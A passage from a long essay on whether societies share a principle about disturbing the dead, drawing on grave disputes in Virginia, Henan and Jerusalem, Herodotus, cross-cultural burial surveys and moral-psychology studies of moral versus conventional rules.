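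The developer's lawyer, Mark Looney, told the county's elected supervisors in July that his client would either preserve the cemetery or move it to another part of the property. Under Virginia law, moving it would need a court's permission. Fredericksburg Free Press' *Grave concerns* (2026) reports that he also called it "an abandoned cemetery", because no descendant had contacted the owner in at least two decades. One supervisor, Darrell English, asked him, "Would you want them to uproot your ancestors like that?" The supervisors voted 4–3 to postpone the decision until archaeologists had investigated.

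Eight days later Bill Shelton came to a meeting of the county's historical commission. He lived a quarter of a mile from the cemetery, said he was a descendant, and had visited it every year for 30 years, according to Fredericksburg Free Press' *Stafford Historical Commission has 'major concerns' with Potomac Creek Campus data center* (2026). He doesn't seem to have known he was supposed to write to the landowner.

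Ground-penetrating radar then found 109 probable graves. The archaeologists' report suggests that many of the dead were enslaved African Americans who had lived and worked there. Potomac Local News' *Stafford hearing on Potomac Creek data center campus Dec. 1* (2026) describes a revised plan that keeps the cemetery in place, with a buffer, a path for visitors and long-term maintenance. The planned buildings have shrunk from up to 975,000 square feet to 850,000. The supervisors scheduled a public hearing and a possible vote on this plan for 1 December 2026.

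The Stafford case does not fit the idea that these disputes are about who may authorise disturbance. Both sides accepted that only a judge could permit the graves to be moved and that only the supervisors could approve the data centre. A court might well have authorised the move, but English and the planning commissioner thought that moving the dead for a data centre would be wrong even with every approval. Looney thought that a careful, lawful move could be decent. Both sides could say they respected the dead, but they disagreed about what that respect requires.

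Objectors in Steubenville, Ohio, made a more modest request, which leaves room for a developer, Woda Cooper Companies, to go ahead with its plan to remove remains from a former Catholic cemetery. By August 2026, at least five people had written to ask the local probate judge to require a "complete, transparent, scientifically sound, and dignified process" before he released any remains, according to The Intelligencer's *Beneath the Surface* (2026).

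Calling the burial grounds in Stafford and at Mamilla "abandoned" had a similar effect, and it was misleading in both places. War had scattered many of the families who would have visited Mamilla. In Virginia, slaveholders had sold relatives away from one another and seldom put the names of the dead on a stone. An AI agent working from documents could easily repeat the lawyer's mistake. If the only record of the Seddon cemetery were its inscriptions, the agent would count four graves, find no living contact for any of them, and conclude that the site had almost no complications. In the 80-year plan, too, a missing contact in the register means only that nobody has written one down.

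### Whose dead count?

Some of the officials behind the Henan campaign understood what a family tomb means and did not want their own ancestors' graves cleared for farmland. Al Jazeera's *Grave outcry on China's Tomb Sweeping Day* reports that an official named Zhao lost his position after he leaked a list of more than 100 senior officials who, like him, had been allowed to leave their family tombs standing while the authorities flattened or moved other people's.

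If the list was accurate, describing the dispute as one about authority would be too generous. A man makes a mistake about authority if he thinks his neighbour's grandmother deserves the same respect as his own but asks the wrong relative for permission to dig her up. If he digs her up because the neighbour can't stop him, and would never disturb his own grandmother, he observes the constraint only for his own family. Every society could respect its own dead and none respect a stranger's. Customs such as famadihana, the Malagasy ritual of rewrapping ancestors, can't rule this out because they involve only a family's own dead.

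The Institute for Palestine Studies makes a similar accusation about Mamilla. It says the Israeli Supreme Court should have applied the laws that protect historic cemeteries even though this one was not Jewish. The accusation is plausible but harder to prove than the one in Henan. To settle it, we would need a case in which Israeli judges decided whether someone could build on a Jewish cemetery of similar age and legal status.

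The evidence from Stafford is more encouraging. Nobody on the board of supervisors is known to have had a relative in the Seddon cemetery. English asked the lawyer to imagine that the dead were his own ancestors, and the board's chairman, Deuntay Diggs, spoke about his mother, who lies in an unmarked grave. Kim Taylor-Wilson, a member of the county's architectural review board, said of the enslaved dead, "They were not property, though the law once called them so." All three extended to strangers a concern that people usually feel first for their own family. Still, they spoke in 2026, in front of voters, about 160 years after slavery ended.

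### Objections that failed

Relatives of the dead in the New York burial ground objected to the disturbance of graves long before 1991. In 1788 free and enslaved black New Yorkers petitioned the city's council to stop medical students from stealing bodies, and the council did nothing. Two months later, reports that the students had also robbed a white churchyard helped to set off a riot that lasted for days, and the state soon passed a law against grave-robbing. The petitioners had cared about their dead as much as the rioters did, but they had no power to make anyone act. Their descendants succeeded two centuries later, when they had the support of a mayor and a congressman.

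People without power therefore leave fewer successful objections in the record, and often fewer objections of any kind. An enslaved family in Virginia could not go to court, and a Palestinian refugee in Jordan could hardly attend a planning meeting in West Jerusalem. Counting the burial grounds that were built over without recorded protest would be a poor way to measure how many societies permit it, because the count would mostly reflect who had been able to complain. The judges in the Mamilla case made this kind of inference when they relied on the lack of objections in 1960.

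Other gaps in the record bias it in the opposite direction. Reporters cover disputes, so a developer who finds three graves, telephones the family and moves a wall seldom makes the news. The famous cases therefore probably make outsiders look more careless of other people's dead than they usually are. They also tend to be cases where the objectors found a lawyer, a politician or a newspaper, which makes successful resistance look more common than it is. In Zhoukou, the million or more tombs that families rebuilt in the fields, at their own expense, after the government had ordered them to be cleared are more telling evidence of what people thought than any court judgment or petition.

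## Is there a shared principle beneath the different rules?

Nearly everyone in these disputes claimed to respect the dead, whatever they wanted to do with the ground. They may have shared a principle and disagreed only about the rules and who had the right to decide. But people may also use the word "respect" for whatever their own society does, in which case they share little more than the word. The Greek historian Herodotus raised this problem in the fifth century BC, also using the treatment of the dead as his example.

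### Darius's offer

Herodotus, in *History*, tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks at his court what payment they would accept to eat their dead fathers. They said they would not do it for any sum. Darius then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what they would take to burn theirs, while the Greeks followed through an interpreter. The Callatiae cried out and told him not to say such things.

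Herodotus told the story to show that Cambyses, an earlier Persian king, must have been insane. After conquering Egypt, Cambyses had opened ancient coffins to inspect the bodies, and mocked and burnt the sacred images in a temple. In the translation on Perseids, an online collection of ancient texts, Herodotus argues that only a madman would ridicule such things, since any nation that compared all the world's customs would "place its own first". He ends by quoting the poet Pindar, that law, or custom, is king of all. A translator's note suggests that Pindar meant something harsher, the natural law by which the strong prevail over the weak, which could also describe what happened in Zhoukou.

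Darius's question is a good test for a side constraint because he asked how much money it would take to make people break their rule. The Greeks and the Callatiae had opposite rules, but neither group named a price, and both treated their rule as one they would not break for money. The story is only an anecdote, though, which Herodotus wrote down decades after Darius died. People who refuse a king's hypothetical offer in front of their friends might also behave differently if the money were real.

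Relativists have drawn a much larger conclusion from it. They argue that because the Greeks believed eating the dead was wrong and the Callatiae believed it was right, the practice is neither right nor wrong in itself, only a matter of opinion. Rachels and Rachels (2019) set out this argument in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* and reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. People have also disagreed about whether the earth is flat, and nobody infers that the earth has no shape.

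They are right about the logic, but their reply does not count against descriptive relativism, the only part of relativism that the burial record can test.

### The cow that might be Grandma

Rachels and Rachels also doubt that the two peoples disagreed as deeply as it seems. They imagine a hungry people who refuse to eat cows because they believe that the souls of dead humans live on in them. People elsewhere who eat beef also think it is wrong to eat a dead relative, but they don't believe that a cow might be one. Both groups have the same value but different beliefs about the facts.

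An earlier edition of *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* applies this to the Callatiae. Perhaps they ate their dead fathers so that the fathers' spirits would live on inside them. On that view, burying a father would look like rejecting him, and burning him like scorn.

This is a guess about a people known mainly from a few lines in Herodotus. The Wari' of the Brazilian Amazon, who ate their dead until the 1960s, are much better documented. Older Wari' who had taken part told the anthropologist Beth Conklin that they had done it out of compassion for the dead person and the family. Close blood relatives did not eat, and left this duty to relatives by marriage. The Wari' thought of the ground as cold, wet and dirty, and when missionaries and officials made them bury their dead instead, many found it a sadder fate for someone they loved. Their main aim in eating the dead was to remove the body,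 which kept the mourners' grief alive, rather than to keep the dead person's spirit inside themselves. Rachels's guess about the motive would have been wrong for the Wari', but his larger point holds for them, because a Greek at a funeral pyre could have understood their reasons.

### Is that too easy?

Anyone determined to find a shared value can always imagine a belief that would explain the difference away. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that people had to check whether anyone actually held such a belief. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he described how Hopi children in Arizona tied strings to birds and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and how adults did not object. He looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found none, and concluded that the Hopi and his American readers really did differ in how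 much they cared about animals. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams later doubted that an outsider could ever be sure of having found every relevant belief. That worry is reasonable, but it also prevents Rachels's side from showing that the two groups share a value.

To apply Brandt's test to graves, we need two groups who believe the same things about death but disagree about disturbing the dead. Italian and Irish Catholics come close, since they share a creed and canon law but differ over exhumation. Land scarcity may explain how the Italian custom began, but it does not explain why Mary, the Irish migrant in Luxembourg, was still shocked after living for two decades in a place where land was scarce.

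It doesn't follow that the Irish and the Italians have different basic values. A man shows respect by taking off his hat in a church and by covering his head in a synagogue. Each community has settled on an arbitrary sign of respect, and people who grow up with it feel the opposite sign as an insult. *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* also accepts that relativists are right that some practices are "merely conventional", and gives funeral customs as an example. The beliefs-not-values reply is therefore too simple for burial, because people who share both beliefs and values can still be appalled by each other's customs.

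Rachels and Rachels also argue that every society must have certain rules, such as a rule against murder, because no society could survive without them. This argument gives little reason to expect every society to protect graves. People have to put corpses somewhere to stay healthy, but they could use a rubbish pit outside the village. If all societies limit what people may do with the dead, we will have to learn that from the record of what societies have done.

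### Fifty-seven societies

The most useful survey is White, Marin and Fessler's *Not just dead meat*. It draws on the Human Relations Area Files, a database of more than a million pages of anthropologists' descriptions. Of 60 cultures chosen to represent the world, 57 had enough information to include. Research assistants read about the best-described funeral custom in each culture and recorded whether relatives saw the body, whether they touched it, and how intimate the contact was.

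Relatives saw the body in 53 of the 57 cultures (93%) and touched it in 51 (89.5%). Usually they washed or dressed it, or did something similar. In four cultures, including the Yanoama of the Amazon, they cut into the body, reached inside it or consumed the remains. Relatives did not touch the body among the Hausa, Klamath, Kurds, Shluh, Wolof and Yakut. The coding has at least one error, because it lists the Klamath under both no contact and moderately intimate contact, but correcting it would barely change the totals.

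People in very different places handle their dead, even though a corpse is unpleasant to touch and can carry disease. White and colleagues' explanation is that close contact gives mourners convincing evidence that the person is dead, which helps them grieve and then form new relationships. If they are right, the pattern could have spread even if nobody held a principle about the dead. But mourners can still have their own reasons, just as parents still love their children even though parental love has an evolutionary explanation.

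White and colleagues surveyed only the time up to the first burial or cremation and deliberately left out secondary burial. Their figures therefore show that people rarely treat a new corpse as rubbish, but not whether people think they may open a grave 80 years later.

The main source on later treatment of the dead is the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that two anthropologists chose in 1969 to represent the world's cultural regions. The current version, Murdock and White's *D-PLACE dataset derived from Murdock and White 1969 'Standard Cross-Cultural Sample'* (2025), lists 93 variables on death, and Sissel Schroeder published codes for secondary disposal of the dead across the sample in 2001. Another set of codes, *STDS91.COD*, draws on work by Rosenblatt, Walsh and Jackson and covers grief and mourning. White and colleagues report that those three lacked the information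 to record how much contact mourners had with the body in 70% of the cultures. A constraint also consists mostly of refusals, and codes like these are better at recording what people did with a body than what they would have refused to do with it.

Christopher Carr's 1995 survey of 31 societies is more helpful on people's reasons. Archaeologists had tended to read burials as a record of rank and social organisation, but Carr found that religious and philosophical beliefs also shaped how people treated their dead, as did physical conditions and the circumstances of the death. This gives Rachels some support. If beliefs about the soul produce many of the differences between customs, those differences are weak evidence of different values. White and colleagues caution, however, that the evidence linking burial customs to afterlife beliefs is inconsistent.

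### Cousins are not independent witnesses

Counting societies can mislead even when each one is coded accurately. Suppose six of ten societies rebury their dead, but five of the six descend from one ancestral people who already did so. The custom then arose perhaps only twice, and counting the five related societies as one lowers the tally from six in ten to two in six. Copying between neighbours distorts the count in the same way. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it at a lecture in 1888.

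White and colleagues reduced the problem by using a sample designed to avoid closely related cultures. They found no significant difference between world regions in how intimately relatives handled the body, and they take this as a sign that many societies developed the same pattern independently.

Cultures that seem unrelated can share ancestry. In *A Controlled Comparative Analysis of Secondary Burial Practices*, Moses (1999) compared four cultures that reburied their dead, chosen for their "obvious unrelatedness": ancient Jericho, the Maya, the Merina of Madagascar and the Berawan of Borneo. But the Merina and the Berawan both speak Austronesian languages, and the ancestors of the Malagasy included settlers from Borneo, who crossed the Indian Ocean well over a thousand years ago. The two cultures are therefore related, though neither descends from the other.

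The same applies to the best-known examples of people who reopen graves as a duty. The Malagasy, the Toraja of Indonesia and the Māori of New Zealand live thousands of miles apart but share Austronesian ancestry, so they may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Greek exhumation and the bone boxes of first-century Jerusalem may also be related, since both come from the eastern Mediterranean. The Maya are a safer independent case, because nobody thinks they learned the custom from either group.

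Conquest can make societies look alike too. The Field Museum's *Societies around the world have buried their dead at home* (2026) reports that Sabina Cveček and four colleagues found burials in or beside houses in 12% of 60 societies that anthropologists had described in the past few centuries, but in about 33% of 49 archaeological cases. The anthropologists had often noted that people used to bury their dead at home and stopped when a major religion or a colonial government arrived. Some of these changes happened long before European colonies existed, so colonisation is only part of the explanation.

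On the Gold Coast, now Ghana, British officials revised the law six times in the late nineteenth century to make people use cemeteries. *Remains at Home*, an extract from the same study in Popular Archaeology, quotes a historical article that gives the reason. People would never sell land that held their elders' remains, so the officials moved burials elsewhere to make the land saleable. The families were observing a side constraint in almost Nozick's sense, and the officials understood this. A survey that recorded Ghanaians a century later as users of public cemeteries would count them as agreeing with the British, even though the law had been used to make people bury their dead there.

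### The enemy's dead

Surveys of custom mostly record how people treat their own dead. The laws of war require armies to respect the enemy's dead as well. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helps develop these laws and monitors how armies follow them. Its legal factsheet *Humanity after Life* (2025) brings together the duties toward the dead from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the two protocols added in 1977, and the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law.

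| | In any armed conflict | Added in conflicts between states |
|---|---|---|
| The body | No looting or mutilation; respectful disposal | Individual burial where possible; cremation only for hygiene, for the dead person's religion, or at a prisoner's or internee's own wish |
| The grave | Armies must respect, maintain and mark it | An official register of graves; access for relatives |
| Exhumation | No comparable detailed rule | Only by agreement between the states, or for overriding public necessity after notice to the home country |

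The Third Geneva Convention requires armies that hold prisoners to bury those who die honourably and, if possible, by the rites of their own religion. It fixes the principle and leaves much of the rule to the dead person's community. But it makes burial the default and cremation the exception, mainly because nobody can identify a body once it has been burnt. The words "if possible" might also exclude some rites, such as the Callatian custom, reported by Herodotus, of eating dead parents.

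Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, but this is weaker evidence of a shared conviction than it appears. About sixty states negotiated the Conventions, at a time when most of Africa and much of Asia had no independent government. The countries that joined later accepted hundreds of articles at once, including those on prisoners, hospitals and occupied territory, and no government would have stayed out because it disliked the provisions on graves. Governments also have a selfish reason to agree, since each wants its own soldiers' bodies back. The detailed rule on exhumation has less support, because it comes from a 1977 protocol that India, Israel and the United States, among others, have not joined.

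Customary law is supposed to rest on what states do in the belief that the law requires it, which would make it better evidence. But in 2006 the US government criticised the ICRC study of customary law for relying too heavily on military manuals and official statements, and too little on what armies did in the field. This is a serious objection to the study as a guide to the law, but it matters less for whether there is a shared principle, because a manual is a fair record of what a government is willing to tell its soldiers is right.

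Another version of the factsheet, the ICRC's *Humanity after life*, describes the treatment of the war dead as a concern "pronounced on by all cultures and religions". That may well be true, but a culture could also rule that enemies' heads should be displayed on the city gate. The treaties are good evidence that no government today will publicly defend such a practice, but much weaker evidence of what people believed before the treaties existed.

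### Never disturb the dead

Any principle shared by all these customs must allow people to disturb human remains in some circumstances. Malagasy families rewrap their ancestors, and Greek villagers would have thought it neglectful to leave Eleni in the ground. People in Jericho were already removing skulls from graves about 9,000 years ago, modelling faces on them in plaster and setting shells in the eyes.

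We also can't defend the candidate principle by treating these peoples as exceptions to a general rule of leaving the dead alone. They don't see themselves as exceptions, because they think leaving the dead alone for ever would need an excuse.

### Don't treat them as waste

A more modest candidate is that people must not treat human remains as rubbish or raw material. People have broken this rule to insult their enemies, but the insult depends on the belief that a corpse is special. In the *Iliad*, Achilles ties Hector's body to his chariot and drags it through the dust. According to Herodotus, Cambyses had the mummy of the pharaoh Amasis taken out of its tomb, whipped and then burnt, which offended both Egyptian and Persian custom. Māori who made an enemy chief's bones into fish hooks relied on the same belief. These cases show that people don't always extend the constraint to their enemies,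 not that they are unaware of it.

What looks to an outsider like abandoning the dead can be a funeral to the family. The Maasai of East Africa traditionally buried few people apart from important men, partly because they thought a corpse harmed the soil, and left everyone else in the bush for hyenas. Yet White and colleagues coded Maasai relatives as handling the body with moderate intimacy. The relatives often smeared it with fat to attract the hyenas, because it was considered a disgrace if no animal ate it.

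The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, come closer to a real exception. The anthropologist James Woodburn reported that they might just bury a body in a shallow grave, or pull the hut down on top of it and move camp. Even this involves some sacrifice, since they give up the place. *Funerals*, in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, notes that foetuses in some societies and the dead of wars and famines are also often disposed of without ceremony. Famine is a poor counterexample, because starving people fail to do many things they think they ought to do. Foetuses are a better one, although the people concerned may not think a foetus is yet a person who can be mourned.

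The strongest counterexamples come from Christian Europe, which had elaborate rules about the dead. From the Middle Ages until the eighteenth century, European apothecaries sold powdered Egyptian mummy as a medicine. Artists used mummy brown, a pigment also made from mummies, into the twentieth century. Nobody meant this as an insult. They used human bodies as a raw material because the dead were so ancient and so foreign that buyers hardly thought of them as people. The painter Edward Burne-Jones seems not to have known what was in his paint. When a friend told him, in about 1881, he fetched the tube and gave it a burial in the garden.

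A worse case came to light in 2009 in Lagos, a port in southern Portugal. Archaeologists excavating the site of a planned car park found the skeletons of more than 150 people in a rubbish dump from the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries. Most were probably enslaved Africans, and some seem to have been tied up when they died or were thrown away. In 1515 the Portuguese king ordered Lisbon to dig a pit for dead slaves, because people were leaving the bodies where dogs could eat them. The dead in Lagos were residents of the town, and their owners would have been horrified to see their own children treated the same way.

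So the candidate principle holds only for the dead whom a society counts as people who matter. Surveys such as White and colleagues' can't easily detect this limit. That survey used only the best-described funeral custom from each culture, and a survey of sixteenth-century Portugal done the same way would record candles, shrouds and prayers but not the dump.

### A good reason and the right person

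The shared principle may be that people can disturb remains only for a reason their society recognises, and with permission from someone entitled to give it. This fits nearly all the cases so far. A Malagasy family may open a tomb, but a stranger may not. Singapore consulted its Islamic council. States at war need an agreement or an overriding public necessity before they disturb remains. Grave robbers are not counterexamples, since they know they are breaking a rule. Egyptian officials were putting tomb robbers on trial more than 3,000 years ago.

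The candidate principle permits too much. In colonial Peru, Spanish law treated the tombs of earlier peoples rather like mines. A prospector could get a licence to dig, and the Crown took a share of the gold. In about 1600, treasure hunters diverted a river to wash away a large part of the Huaca del Sol, a great adobe pyramid near the coast. They had a reason that their society recognised and permission from an authority, so they met the principle's conditions. The principle would rule out what they did only if the reason and the authority had to be ones that the dead person's own people would accept. But it would then no longer be universal, because the Spanish plainly did not accept that requirement.

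People also disagree about which reasons are good enough. Hubert, an anthropologist who wrote about disputes over museum collections, describes two extremes. Some specialists want to keep bones in museums or universities to study disease and biological change. Others believe that the burial rite expressed the dead person's last intentions, and that nobody may disturb the remains, however old they are, even if scholars end up with a distorted picture of the past. Both sides accept that disturbance needs a reason, but they disagree about whether knowledge is a good enough one.

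### A say for the family

Relatives have some role almost everywhere. They handled the body in 51 of White and colleagues' 57 cultures. Kingsley (1985), in *Kin Groups and Mortuary Practices*, studied 115 societies and found that burial customs often marked the dead person's kin group, particularly the clan. However, neither finding shows that relatives could refuse anything, since a daughter may wash her father's body exactly as a priest tells her to.

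States have also deliberately excluded families from decisions about their dead. England's Murder Act of 1752 required an executed murderer's body to be dissected by surgeons or hung in chains, and forbade burial until one of these had been done. Parliament wanted to make the sentence more terrifying, and it expected people to fear losing their grave as well as their life. After gunmen attacked the Russian city of Nalchik in 2005, the authorities refused to return the dead attackers' bodies to their families and had the bodies cremated. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2013 that this automatic refusal had violated the relatives' right to private and family life.

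These laws disprove the claim that every society gives relatives a say. They don't show that relatives' wishes don't matter in those societies, since the punishment worked only because the family's claim was normally so strong. Singapore is a better counterexample than either law. Its government decided that the land mattered more than families' wishes, so families can't veto clearance even though nobody is punishing them.

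### Is what's left worth having?

The principle that holds up best under these tests is narrow. People treat the remains of those they count as their own differently from ordinary matter, and they expect anyone who departs from the customary treatment to justify it. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. It comes from regions with little or no early contact with one another, and people have made real sacrifices to keep to the principle. The Hadza example shows that it may require very little. The record doesn't support such a principle for strangers, slaves and enemies until quite recently, and since then mostly in written rules rather than in practice.

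This principle is thin but not empty, because it would rule out some plans for the 80-year graves without help from a local rule. The cheapest way to deal with old bones is to leave them in the soil that the digger brings up and send it all to landfill. A planner could save more by doing the work at night, so that nobody could object. No society in this record would accept either for its own dead, so an agent could reject both without knowing which country it was in.

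The shared principle gives little guidance beyond such cases. It can't settle whether 80 years is long enough before a grave is reused, whether the bones should be reburied deeper or moved to an ossuary, or whether a cousin's objection should stop the work. Leaving a grave alone when in doubt isn't always safe either. In Potamia, a manager who protected every grave from disturbance would have left the dead under the weight of the earth, while their mothers waited for them to be exhumed.

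A case that the ICRC cites on the suffering of relatives shows how much the local rule adds. In 1986 soldiers in Suriname attacked Moiwana, a village of the N'djuka, who descend from Africans who had escaped from slavery, and killed at least 39 people. The survivors fled and could not recover the bodies. When the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on the case in 2005, the judges hardly needed an expert to know that leaving people unburied was wrong, but they needed the N'djuka to explain their burial rules. Each body has to lie in the burial ground of the right descent group, after rites that must be followed exactly. Otherwise, the N'djuka believe, the spirits of the dead may make their living relatives ill. The authorities had apparently burnt some of the bodies at a mortuary. Cremation is an ordinary way to deal with unclaimed remains in much of the world, but the N'djuka, like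 the Callatiae, find it deeply offensive.

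## Are constraints on killing, lying and stealing as variable as those on graves?

The judges in the Moiwana case needed the N'djuka to explain why burning the bones was an outrage, but nobody had to explain why killing the villagers was wrong. This contrast suggests that burial rules vary because they are mere customs, while rules against killing, lying and stealing are much the same everywhere. Psychologists have been testing whether people distinguish between these two kinds of rule since the 1970s, and one of their experiments involves a grave.

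### Hitting and pyjamas

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues told children short stories about misbehaviour. In some, a child hits another child, and in others, a child wears pyjamas to school. Children said that both were wrong, so the researchers asked whether each would still be wrong at a school in another country, or if the head teacher said there was no rule against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children distinguished between the two by their fourth birthday. They said that hitting was wrong everywhere, whatever the head teacher said, but that wearing pyjamas was fine if the school allowed it.

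Turiel called rules like the one against hitting "moral" and rules like the one against pyjamas "conventional". He thought that people treat a rule as moral when breaking it causes harm, is unjust or violates someone's rights, and that conventions just help people coordinate.

London's 75-year wait before reusing a grave looks like a convention, since Parliament could change it and a Londoner need not think Singapore's 15-year limit is morally wrong. But people in different places may disagree about whether the same rule is a convention or a moral rule. A gravedigger in Drammen would probably regard the Irish refusal to reuse graves as a local custom. Mary, the Irish migrant in Luxembourg, was shocked by reuse even though the local authorities allow it. We would expect that reaction from someone who saw the refusal as a moral rule, though being shocked by something isn't quite the same as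 judging it to be wrong.

In 1987 Richard Shweder and two colleagues published a challenge to Turiel that also involved the dead. They asked orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, and Americans in Chicago about an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong, but the Hindus thought it was a serious transgression, and their answers to the further questions fitted the moral pattern. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Hindus believed the chicken would prevent the father's soul from reaching salvation, so they did see a victim.

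Moral rules may differ because people hold different factual beliefs rather than different values, as when people refuse to eat a cow because they think it might be Grandma. This explanation works for some burial rules, such as those of the N'djuka, who fear illness if they break them. It works less well for English people who recoil from grave reuse without believing that the dead can feel anything.

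### A promise to visit a grave

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to address Turiel's reply by asking people directly whether anyone was hurt. They interviewed 360 adults and children, rich and poor, in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. The stories described acts the researchers expected people to find offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up her old flag and cleans the bathroom with it. A family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. A man promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then doesn't because he is too busy.

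For comparison, they included a story in which a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him. After each story, they asked people to imagine one country where the act was common and another where nobody did it, and to say whether both customs were all right or one was wrong. The table gives the percentage of adults who said one custom was wrong.

| Adults | Breaking the promise to visit the grave | Pushing the boy off the swing |
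|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 87% | 83% |
| Recife, students | 28% | 50% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 53% | 87% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 23% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 40% | 87% |
| Philadelphia, students | 20% | 67% |

Poorer adults in Recife condemned the neglect of the grave about as widely as the attack on a child. Across the six groups, the share who condemned the neglect varied by 67 percentage points, and the share who condemned the attack varied by 37. Social class generally mattered more than city, and students in Philadelphia answered more like students in Brazil than like their poorer neighbours. Small differences mean little because each group had only 30 people, but the differences described here are large.

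Belief that the mother's spirit was harmed explains little of this. Only 11% of adults thought the broken promise might hurt anyone besides the son, usually the mother's spirit, while 42% thought it wrong in any country. Haidt and colleagues also reanalyzed all the offensive stories using only answers from people who found an act both harmless and upsetting. Poorer adults in Recife still judged the acts wrong in any country 76% of the time, compared with 10% for students in Philadelphia.

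However, the story is flawed as evidence about graves. The most common reason people gave for condemning the son was that he had broken his promise, and they might have said the same if the promise had nothing to do with a grave. He also neglected the grave rather than disturbing it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also identifies problems with the method. Haidt and colleagues asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, which doesn't separate moral rules from conventions, because schools also punish children for wearing the wrong uniform. Nor did they ask whether the act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues (2016 and 2020) used questions much closer to Turiel's own, about acts such as defecating in a Buddhist temple. Many of the acts that people called harmless still produced the moral pattern of answers.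 The encyclopedia concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether Turiel's definition holds across cultures, but these results make it hard to dismiss a rule about the dead as a convention just because nobody can point to a victim.

### Stealing from whom?

If Turiel is right about harm, rules that protect a living victim should vary less than rules about graves. The largest survey that bears on this is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019). *Is It Good to Cooperate?* argues that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicts that every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

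The researchers searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies and found 962 cases in which one of the seven behaviours was considered good or bad. It was considered good in 961 of them. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people for stealing openly because it showed that they weren't afraid of their victims. But seven other passages about the Chuuk recorded approval of respect for property. The researchers found such approval in texts on 54 of the 60 societies, but they found evidence on fairness, which they had defined narrowly, for only nine.

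A score of 961 out of 962 counts heavily against the view that societies can approve of anything. But the method was much better at finding agreement than at finding its limits. A passing mention of "property rights" was enough to count as approval. The coding guide defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a people who admired cattle raids on their neighbours would still qualify. Curry and colleagues noticed considerable variation in who could own what, and the property included slaves, so a society that returned runaways to their owners could count as respecting property.

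Another problem is that "theft" and "murder" already mean wrongful taking and wrongful killing. Every society with such words will condemn what they describe, just as every society approves of "respect" for the dead. We learn little from universal agreement that murder is wrong until we know which killings each society counts as murder.

Killing and lying are not among the seven categories. Curry and colleagues list truth-telling among the things their theory may or may not explain. Killing appears in their coding guide mainly as something people might praise, since the examples of good behaviour include avenging a relative's death and going to war to defend the group.

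In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise things that have little to do with cooperation, such as the treatment of the dead. He doubted that any culture is entirely indifferent to what happens to a loved one's corpse. Curry and colleagues replied that people moralise disgust only when it helps to solve a cooperative problem, such as the danger to public health from corpses. That might explain why people bury a body promptly, but they still object to moving bones after 80 years, when the bones are dry and no danger to anyone.

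### Far away, long ago or with permission

By Turiel's test, a theft should be just as wrong if it happened in another country or a chief approved it. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, checked this with 237 adults. The participants came from five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, from a Ukrainian village, and from Californian cities. They heard seven stories, including one about a theft, one about a rape, one about a man beating his wife, and two about lies. In one of the stories about lies, a man spreads a false rumour that his rival is a thief. In the other, a man who started a fight bribes a witness to blame the innocent party.

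On average, about 95% of people rated each act as bad or extremely bad. This is good evidence that people in very different places condemn lies that hurt someone. It is not evidence about harmless lies, such as praising a host's terrible cooking, and judgments of those may well vary more.

The researchers then asked people to rate each act again, supposing that a local authority figure had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely if they had happened long ago or far away. In four, an authority's approval also made their judgments less severe. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports a similar pattern in Los Angeles and Seoul.

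There are two reasons for caution. Someone who has just called a theft extremely bad, and then hears the same question with one detail changed, may assume that the detail is supposed to matter. People may also have reported how the inhabitants of the distant place would judge the act, rather than how they judged it themselves. Fessler and colleagues think this second explanation unlikely, because distance softened people's judgements of some stories much more than others. People generally still thought the distant acts were bad, but they seem to have relaxed their standards slightly, as Europeans did to a greater extent for Egyptian mummies, which were both ancient and foreign.

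### Which excuses count?

Most readers will hardly blame a man who walks off with someone else's bag because he thinks it is his own. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people elsewhere agree. They told 322 people in ten societies about a theft, a blow, a poisoned well and a broken food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate or the person had a motive for it, and in others it was an accident or the person had a reason to avoid it.

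Overall, intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about five. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village. It was too small to be statistically significant among the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa, in Fiji.

The role of intent varied most between societies for theft. It hardly varied for the food taboo, because intent made little difference to the taboo anywhere. If variation were a special feature of rules without victims, it should have been greatest for the food taboo. Barrett and colleagues also tested excuses for hitting someone, including self-defence, insanity and needing to reach a bucket to put out a fire. People in every society took such circumstances into account, but how much they did so varied greatly.

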